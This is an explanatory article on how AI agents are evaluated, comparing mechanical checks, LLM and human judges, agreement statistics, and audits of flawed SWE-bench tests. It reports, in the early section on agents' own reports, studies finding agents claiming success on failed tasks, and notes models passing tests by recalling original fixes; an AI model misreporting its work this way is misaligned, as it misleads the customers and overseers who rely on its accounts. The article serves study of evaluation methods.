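# Mechanical checks and human or AI judges in the evaluation of AI agents

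## What are a mechanical check, a judge and an adjudicator?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, repeating this until the task ends. The tools might search a customer database, edit files or issue a refund. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers' requests, analyse data and draft reports. In each case, a person or an automated system has to decide whether the work is acceptable.

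An evaluator is anything that returns a verdict on an agent's work, and a criterion is one condition that the work must meet. Evaluators come in two kinds. A mechanical check is a fixed procedure, such as a test suite, that always returns the same verdict on the same input. A judge is a person or a language model that reads the work and interprets it to decide how good it is. When evaluators disagree, an adjudicator gives the final ruling.

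### What an agent leaves behind

An evaluator can examine up to four things after an agent finishes a task. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is the state of the files or database entries afterwards. The agent has often also produced a deliverable, which is what the user asked for, such as a report, a proof or a code change. These categories can overlap, since a code change is also part of the final state. The fourth is the agent's own report of what it did, usually its last message.

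An agent's account of what it did can contradict the actual result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked. The customer cares whether the reservation exists in the database, which the message doesn't prove.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In 1,730 of them, the final state did not match the correct one. Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of these failures into claims of completion and admissions of failure or handovers to a human. The agent had claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and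 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecoms failures, where the simulated customer could also check the state. The patterns are crude, though human labels matched them on 91.5% of a sample of 200. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence about its work, at least where nobody else can check the state.

### The test oracle and the oracle problem

Software testers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can easily automate feeding a program thousands of inputs, but checking whether the outputs are right is much harder. In 1978, William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for whatever does this checking.

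*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines an oracle as a function that takes what the tester did to a program and what the program did in response, and returns true or false. If the program is supposed to square its input, the oracle takes the input i and the output o and tests whether o = i². The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no verdict for some inputs. The survey also allows for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

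Barr and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. They concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. A program that squares numbers is easy to check because anyone can square a number, but a tester of a weather model or a search engine has no list of correct answers to compare the output with.

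Testers can partly work around this problem. Elaine Weyuker, who wrote about "non-testable" programs in 1982, described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same job. The tester compares the two programs' outputs. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but matching outputs may share the same mistake. Testers can also check a property that any correct answer must have. For example, adding a restriction to a search should never produce more results, and a tester can confirm this without knowing what the right results are. A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program was meant to do. When these methods are not enough, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program is for.

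*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) distinguishes benchmarks from live services. The designers of a benchmark such as tau2-bench write down the correct answer or final state for each task in advance. These records are called gold annotations, and a script can compare the database with them. For example, if a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel, the gold annotation contains no cancellation, so an agent that cancels anyway fails the comparison. An airline using the same agent with real customers has no gold annotations for their future requests, so it usually has a language model read the conversation and return a verdict. In Im's experiment, an agent made the forbidden cancellation, the conversation ended politely, and the model passed the agent.

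### "Deterministic" means repeatable

Software testers call a mechanical check a deterministic oracle. A deterministic procedure always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. For example, a script that compares answers with a faulty answer key will make the same errors on every run.

Anthropic reports a case from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. The grading script marked 96.12 as wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…, and it would have rejected that good answer on every run. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. Those two scores don't show how much of the difference came from rounding alone.

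Software testers have learned to expect their oracles to be wrong sometimes. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics that help testers make decisions but can lead them to the wrong one. Im makes the corresponding point about benchmarks, that comparison with a gold annotation always yields a verdict but the verdict may not be valid.

### Judges and adjudicators

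A human judge might be an engineer reviewing a code change or a lawyer reading a draft contract. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the standard for calibrating other evaluators, but notes that it is slow and expensive. Human judges can also disagree. Im and a colleague read the same policy document and labelled the same 120 customer-service conversations, but their initial labels for the agent's compliance with the policy matched in only 65% of them.

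An LLM judge is a language model that receives the work in a prompt and returns a verdict, often with reasons. The prompt may include a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. Because models normally generate text with some randomness, the same judge can return different verdicts on identical input.

A judge that follows a rubric is still a judge, not a mechanical check. If the rubric asks whether the agent explained the refund clearly, the judge still has to decide what counts as clear. A test script that a computer runs is a mechanical check, even if a language model wrote it.

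A person, a model or a simple rule can act as adjudicator. In Im's study, the LLM judge read each conversation twice, and when its two verdicts differed, a rule counted the result as a pass. The two human annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. They met, reviewed the evidence again and recorded a written justification for each final label, so they served as both judges and adjudicators. An adjudicator's ruling ends the process, but it can still be wrong.

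### False passes and false fails

An evaluator can give a false pass, which accepts unacceptable work, or a false fail, which rejects acceptable work. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and so never gives a false pass. They call it complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and so never gives a false fail. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but achieving both is generally impossible.

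The two errors also have different consequences. A false pass allows the bad refund to be issued or the broken code to be released, while a false fail wastes good work and, on a benchmark, makes a capable agent look weak.

For example, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long data analyses, uses an LLM judge to mark the agents' answers. People who had not seen the judge's verdicts re-marked 450 of these answers, chosen so that the judge had passed 225 and failed 225.

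| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 203 | 22 (false passes) | 225 |
| Judge failed | 9 (false fails) | 216 | 225 |
| Total | 212 | 238 | 450 |

The false-pass rate depends on the denominator. The 22 false passes are 4.9% of all the sampled answers, 9.2% of those that humans marked incorrect, and 9.8% of those that the judge passed. People quote all three figures under similar names. Only the last applies directly to the rest of the benchmark, because the sample was designed to contain equal numbers of answers that the judge passed and failed. If the judge passes far fewer than half of all answers in the benchmark, the other two figures will change.

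### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same verdict again on the same case, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

LLM judges can behave like that scale. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, mostly on picking the better of two answers. The study repeated the same comparisons to check whether the verdicts held, and showed each pair in both orders to check whether a judge favoured one position. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. None was that extreme, but Qwen 3 8B showed a similar pattern. It had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but the share of its verdicts that went to the first position was 19 percentage points away from the even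 split that an unbiased judge would show.

Im found a similar gap in agent evaluation. Across 2,160 customer-service conversations, the LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2%, but matched the benchmark's comparison of final states on 56.2%. The judge was too consistent for random variation to be the main reason for the disagreement. These figures don't show which evaluator was wrong, since a comparison with gold annotations can err too. Settling that requires a reference independent of both and a decision about what "right" means. Im's annotators answered three separate questions for each conversation: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. An evaluator can be accurate on one of these questions and inaccurate on another.

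Reliability is still worth testing first. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes a two-phase procedure in which a judge must give consistent verdicts when its prompt is reworded before it is compared with humans. This order makes sense because a judge that passes a piece of work under one wording and fails it under another must be wrong once. The first phase also needs no human labels, which may be part of the reason people so often use repeatability as a substitute for accuracy.

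### Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to measure agreement between a judge and a human, or between two humans, is the percentage of items on which they give the same verdict. A well-known flaw is that this percentage can be high even when one of them ignores the items. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, Bland imagines one observer who answers "no" to 80 of 100 questions and another who answers "no" to all 100 without looking at the cases. They agree on 80% of the questions.

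Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave passes without regard to the work. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, which is the score Bland's lazy observer gets.

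Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. If each passes half the items, the probability that both pass an item by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that both fail it is the same, so chance agreement is 0.50. If each passes 90 items, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves much less room to do better than chance.

| | Each rater passes 50 | Each rater passes 90 |
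|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower value reflects real disagreement about the rarer verdict, which is often the one that matters. Each rater passes 90 items and fails ten, but the other rater confirms only five of those ten failures.

But kappa can also be low for accurate raters when most items belong to one category. By Bland's formula, two raters who are each right 95% of the time, whatever the item, have a kappa of 0.81 when half the items are truly acceptable, 0.61 when 90% are, and 0.14 when 99% are. So kappas from two benchmarks with very different pass rates are hard to compare, and the usual verbal labels (0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial") are only a rough guide. Bland points out that what counts as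 good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used.

Im's annotators ran into this effect. After a first round of labelling on the policy question, they met, narrowed the criterion to whether the final state complied with the policy, and relabelled all 120 conversations. Raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, while kappa slipped from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 0.49 to about 0.63 (calculated from the kappa formula). The meeting therefore appears to have helped if judged by raw agreement, but not if judged by kappa.

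Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors. In the *LongDS-Bench* audit, agreement was 93.1% and kappa was 0.86. Because the judge had passed exactly half of the sample, chance agreement was 0.50 regardless of the human verdicts, so kappa would still have been 0.86 if all 31 disagreements had been false passes.

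## Where does mechanical checking stop?

A mechanical check can settle a criterion when a fixed procedure, applied to facts on record, gives the exact answer without interpretation. Any other criterion needs a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) draws this line for agents that work under financial and other regulations. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a company keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but a judge has to decide whether a disclosure is adequate.

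Whether a check requires interpretation doesn't depend on how difficult it is. Confirming that 40,000 log files all go back two years is tedious, and a person would probably make mistakes, but it takes no interpretation. Rudeness to a customer is easy to recognize, but recognizing it does take interpretation, and a script that searches for insults would miss most of the ways an agent can be rude. Rhodes therefore separates the verdict on a particular case, which may be uncertain, from the type of the criterion, which is the same for every case. In regulatory text, language models are unreliable at telling criteria that require interpretation from those that don't.

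The words "on record" matter too, because the agent may have written the record itself. One rule in Rhodes's data forbids an agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A script could read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would show only what the agent entered, not whether the customer consented. Rhodes accepts a check only if it reads fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write. If customers gave consent by ticking a box on a web form outside the agent's control, a script could check whether they had ticked it. Whether a script can check a criterion therefore depends on what the company records as well as on how the criterion is worded.

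### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas whoever applies a standard decides what it requires after they have acted. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, so a tax schedule can run to hundreds of lines and still be a rule.

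The drafters of a rule interpret it once, when they write it, but somebody has to interpret a standard again for every case. This gets slow and expensive when an agent takes thousands of actions a day. Rhodes estimates that running a check takes microseconds, while asking an LLM judge takes seconds, plus the price of the tokens.

Drafters cannot do all of the interpreting in advance, though. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The drafters never thought about toy cars, so they never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for the children's fun. Hart says such gaps arise because people who write rules don't know every situation that will come up and haven't fully worked out what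 they want. He calls the resulting uncertainty in borderline cases "open texture".

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller questioned even the supposedly plain cases. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is much less certain that the ban should keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as claiming that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself, whereas Hart held that rules have a clear core and an uncertain fringe.

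Evaluators of agents don't have to settle that dispute, but the truck example applies to them too. A script can apply every word of a criterion correctly and still return a verdict that the criterion's writers would reject. Benchmark designers can limit this problem by choosing the cases and removing odd ones, but a company with real customers has to take whatever cases come.

Hart also says that fixed rules work well where one feature matters so much that few circumstances could outweigh it, as with killing. They also work well where the content of the rule hardly matters as long as everyone follows the same one, as with which side of the road to drive on. Many mechanical criteria for agents are of the second kind. For example, it makes little difference whether an agent writes dates with the day or the month first, as long as it always uses the order the next program requires.

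### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. Finding a proof in formal logic has this feature if a proof checker is available, even though the programs of 1973 usually failed to find proofs of difficult theorems. Designing a house does not have this feature, because the architect has no definite test of a good design at the outset.

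Simon's discussion of chess shows that a criterion can need no interpretation and still be too difficult to check mechanically. The "best move" in a position has an exact meaning, and in principle a computer could find it by searching every continuation. In practice the search is far too large, so chess programs maximise an approximate score instead. An evaluator with a criterion like this also has to use a substitute. Simon therefore requires that the test take only a practicable amount of computation.

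He also doubts that there is a sharp boundary. He thinks nearly all problems in the world are ill structured, and become well structured only when people prepare them for a solver. Rhodes seems to disagree, treating the type as a fixed property of the criterion, but the two views are compatible if "criterion" means the final wording. A client who wants "a good house" may eventually ask for three bedrooms, a south-facing kitchen and a cost below $400,000. A surveyor can check each item, but the list is not quite what the client wanted, and no procedure could have derived it from the original wish.

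### The kinds of mechanical check

**Exact match** compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It suits answers that have one canonical form, such as a ticket number or a choice between "positive" and "negative". A script can also compare many answers that can be written in more than one way. Field order doesn't matter in JSON, a text format for structured data, so the script can parse two JSON objects and compare their fields. It can allow a tolerance for numbers and test whether two formulas are algebraically equal. The evaluator should set these rules before seeing the agent's mistakes, or they may choose ones that accept those mistakes.

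A mechanical check is enough if every correct answer reduces to one form, or if a program can execute the answer to see whether it works. If correct answers can differ in what they include and how they present it, as summaries do, the evaluator needs a judge with a rubric. Anthropic contrasts a company's third-quarter revenue, which suits exact match, with research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive. Even for the revenue figure, exact match doesn't check how the agent reached the answer, so a lucky guess passes.

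**Format and count checks** test the form of an agent's work. A script can confirm that a report has fewer than 2,000 words, that it cites at least three sources or that the agent finished within ten turns. Static analysis is a more elaborate check of this kind, in which a program inspects code for type errors or known security problems without running it. These checks establish very little about content. The three sources may be irrelevant or contradict the sentences that cite them, and someone has to read them to find out.

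**Comparison of final states** checks what the agent changed. For some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, a script checks a shop's backend for the order. OSWorld, which covers whole operating systems, uses scripts to inspect files, application settings and database contents. A script that compares the entire state with the correct one also catches changes that nobody requested. The comparison doesn't cover what the agent told the customer unless the system stores the conversation as part of the state.

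A comparison also cannot determine whether an outcome the designers didn't foresee is acceptable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of tau2-bench while handling a flight booking. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. The airline might object to the use of the loophole, and deciding whether it is acceptable requires judging what the policy is for.

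**Test execution** runs the agent's code on chosen inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported problems in popular Python projects, accepts a code change only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. This establishes how the program behaves only on the tested inputs, and only if the tests are right, which they sometimes aren't. The program could still fail on other inputs or be hard for another engineer to understand and maintain.

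Metamorphic relations let testers check a program when nobody knows the correct answer. In this method, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, the tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks a relation that the outputs must satisfy. For example, restricting a search should never produce more results. For the sine function, sin(π − x) equals sin x, so a program has a fault if its results for 1.234 and π − 1.234 differ by more than rounding error. The method also works on an agent that analyses data, where shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet should not change the average the agent reports for a column.

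Satisfying a relation such as sin(π − x) = sin x is necessary for a sine program to be correct but not sufficient, because a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies it. Testers can add more relations to rule out such programs, but choosing them requires someone who understands what the program is supposed to compute.

Proof checkers have the widest reach. A computer can check each step of a proof, and the proof covers every case of the theorem rather than only the inputs somebody chose for a test suite.

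### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have a huge number of steps, so mathematicians leave the checking to software. Most of them use Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

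On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct one day later.

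They explained their reasons in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through four conditions:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers settled the last three conditions. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. To test the third condition, the community wrote a short file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it against Alpöge's theorem. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded many of these checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the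 main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Using several checkers was a sensible precaution, because earlier in the year developers had found a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid one, assuming that set theory is consistent. This leaves very little doubt about the fourth condition.

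People have to check the first condition, because no program can compare a formal statement with what mathematicians have meant by the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. They were well placed to do so here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that the statement was already part of Mathlib. Experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it, and its writers could not have shaped it to fit the proof, which did not yet exist. People also had to read only a short statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines of proof.

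A formal statement can contain errors that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

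Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, since an agent can prove it and the checker will accept the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main theorem of its paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the conjecture would be wrong, even though the checker made no error.

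Some formal statements are too long to read easily. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false and so have no proof. This evidence is reasonable but much weaker than what the community had for the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

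### Anthropic's working advice

Few agents produce work that a proof checker can examine. For the rest, Anthropic recommends mechanical checks where possible, LLM judges where necessary or where extra flexibility helps, and human judges used sparingly to validate the others. Mechanical checks are fast and cheap to run, and an engineer can trace the cause of a strange result, but they reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. LLM judges handle varied answers better but cost more.

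Anthropic illustrates the advice with an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Scripts check that the support ticket is resolved, the refund has gone through and the agent took no more than ten turns. They also check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and sent a confirmation. An LLM judge reads the conversation to decide whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answers on the policy it had looked up.

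The identity check conflicts slightly with another piece of Anthropic's advice, to grade what the agent produced instead of the path it took. Anthropic found that agents often reach good results by routes the designers hadn't anticipated, so a script that requires a particular sequence of tool calls fails them unfairly. But sometimes a step is required regardless of the result. A refund to the right person is still a security failure if the agent never verified who was asking. A script should check for a step only where the company would object to a good result reached without it.

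The advice to use mechanical checks "where possible" is sound if "possible" means that a script can settle the criterion as people understand it. With enough ingenuity, an engineer can write a script that returns a verdict on almost anything, including empathy, which it could score by counting apologies. If any such verdict were enough, the advice would replace many of the judgements that matter with word counts.

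### A worked example: disclosing conflicts of interest

Suppose an agent gives investment advice for a firm. It must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days and explain them clearly. Rhodes uses the first part of this requirement as an example, and the demand for clarity makes the example a little harder. The agent recommends a fund whose manager pays the firm a commission.

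The requirement reads like one condition, but it contains several:

| Criterion | Evaluator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's register lists an interest in the fund | Check | Register of commissions and holdings |
| The interest is material | Judge | Register entry, size of the investment, client's circumstances |
| The client received a disclosure | Check | Mail server's delivery log |
| It arrived within three business days | Check | Two timestamps and a calendar of public holidays |
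| It gives the fund's name and the commission rate | Check | Text of the disclosure, compared with the register |
| It explains the conflict clearly | Judge | Text of the disclosure |

A script can check the deadline with simple arithmetic once somebody has decided when the clock starts. The requirement doesn't specify whether that is when the agent recommends the fund or when the firm first agrees to take the commission, and an engineer who writes the script without asking will decide it by accident. If the firm chooses the recommendation and the agent makes it on a Thursday, a disclosure that arrives the following Wednesday is late, because the three business days are Friday, Monday and Tuesday. If that Monday is a public holiday, Wednesday becomes the third business day and the disclosure is on time. Both timestamps must come from systems that the agent cannot edit.

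The firm can assign criteria wrongly in two ways, and Rhodes points out that the consequences are unequal. If it uses a script to check materiality, the script will pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and the firm will certify compliance that nobody has assessed and may never discover the violations it missed. If it sends the deadline to an LLM judge, it pays for an unnecessary model call to compare two dates, but that expense appears on its bill.

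If the firm replaces "material" with "a commission of more than $500", a script can check the rule without a judge, but it will be checking a different rule. The agent would not have to disclose a $450 commission on a $5,000 investment, which is 9% of the client's money, but would have to disclose a $600 commission on $2 million, which is 0.03%. A percentage threshold would handle both cases better, but it would miss a fund that pays no commission and belongs to the chief executive's brother.

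Hart calls this freezing the meaning of a term. The drafters pick out some features of the plain cases and treat them as decisive everywhere, which makes the rule predictable but decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve. Rhodes cites a similar attempt in psychiatry, where more specific diagnostic criteria increased agreement between clinicians without increasing validity. The $500 threshold could likewise raise agreement between evaluators to 100% while making their verdicts worse.

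Clarity is even harder to check mechanically. The firm might require fewer than 150 words and a good score on a readability formula, which mostly rewards short words and short sentences. The agent could easily pass by writing "We may have an interest in some funds. Fees may apply," but the client would learn almost nothing from it. If the firm also trained the agent to score well on this check, it would reward sentences like these.

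Whether a script can settle a legal question depends on who chooses the substitute. Hart gives the example of a legislature that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and lets an administrative body define what is fair. If a financial regulator defined "material" as more than $500, that threshold would be the law, and a script could settle the legal question even if the definition were crude. When the firm's own engineers choose the threshold, the legal requirement does not change. Their script measures something related to materiality, so the firm should report the result as "commission above $500" rather than "no material conflict", which the script cannot establish.

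The firm can still save some of the judge's time. Hart notes that even a vague standard has indisputable cases at the extremes, so the firm could treat every commission above 5% as material and send all other interests, including the brother's fund, to the judge. It can also narrow the judge's question. Anthropic suggests that a task is well specified when two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. "Explains the conflict clearly" probably fails that test. "A client with no financial training could tell from this message who pays whom, how much, and why it might affect the advice" is more likely to pass, although a judge still has to read the message to decide.

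## What do mechanical checks get wrong or leave out?

Mechanical checks have three common faults. A check may reject valid work, usually because its writer had only one solution in mind. It may accept incomplete work because it covers only part of what the task requires. Checks may also miss a serious flaw, such as unreadable code, because nobody wrote a check for it.

People notice when a check rejects good work more often than when it accepts bad work. When every model fails the same task, somebody eventually looks at the test. A pass rarely makes anyone suspicious, so bad work can be counted as a success for years. Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where researchers can rerun tests on thousands of patches (code changes).

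### A test that only one solution can pass

Pyreverse, a component of the Python code inspector Pylint, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the annotations that give a variable's type. For a class whose constructor contained `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. This complaint became a task in SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the complaint and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests.

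The developer who originally fixed Pylint put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that the test file imports that function by name, although the user's complaint never mentions it. If an agent writes the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, Python can't find `get_annotation`, raises an import error, and stops before running any test in the file. The agent then fails the task even if its diagrams are correct. An engineer could read the patch and see that it works, but SWE-bench Verified has no judge who could overturn the failed check.

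OpenAI calls tests like this one "narrow" because they enforce details of one implementation. It calls tests "wide" if they check for things the task description leaves out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with a function called `nthroot_mod` in a single change. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they had read about but failed the tests for the other two.

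In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay on designing tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) attributes many unfair tests to the fact that task writers solve a task first, then write tests that their solution passes. Any choice they made in the solution, such as a function name or the wording of an error message, can end up in the tests. They have no easy way to notice, because their own solution always passes. Bercovich has seen tests check that the agent installed Pandas, a data analysis library, for tasks that never asked for it.

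When a test checks for things the instruction doesn't require, each extra condition makes it more likely to reject a correct solution. Suppose a test depends on five choices that the instruction leaves open, and a competent agent has an 80% chance of making each one as the test's author did. If the choices are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of correct solutions will pass.

SWE-bench and its successors have this weakness by design, because they take their tests from the same code change as the original fix. The developers wrote those tests to confirm that this one change worked, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for evaluators of web agents, found that rule-based scoring also under-reports success on web tasks.

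### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024, OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and three engineers reviewed each problem. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI kept 500 problems and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 problems its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem an engineer had flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

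That makes 82 flawed problems. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500, so unfair tests could explain a large part of the best models' remaining failures. They probably don't explain all of them, because models sometimes pass unfair tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes, so a high score on tasks like this may reflect what the model remembers.

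OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. In July it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too. The best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

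The 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five software engineers formed an opinion of each task from its description, tests and original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
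|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In one simple example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specifies one space, but the hidden test accepts only two.

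The percentages for the whole benchmarks assume that the unreviewed tasks are sound, but some of those tasks probably have tests that are too lenient. Choosing problems that o3 often failed works well for finding unfair tests but poorly for finding tests that let bad patches through. The filter for SWE-bench Pro used attempts of all kinds but relied partly on records of failures. Even among the tasks it flagged, the two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

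*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports different results from an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. It lists lenient tests as the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supply an email address. The post also describes tests that only a wrong solution can pass. The developers of a program called flipt had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark uses tests from before the correction. These tests require the program to answer "false" when asked whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it.

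### Tests that accept incomplete work

Estimates of how many bad patches pass SWE-bench Verified have risen as researchers have written harder tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used language models to generate extra tests and found 26 problems whose original tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the benchmark's 500 problems. It then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents, and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

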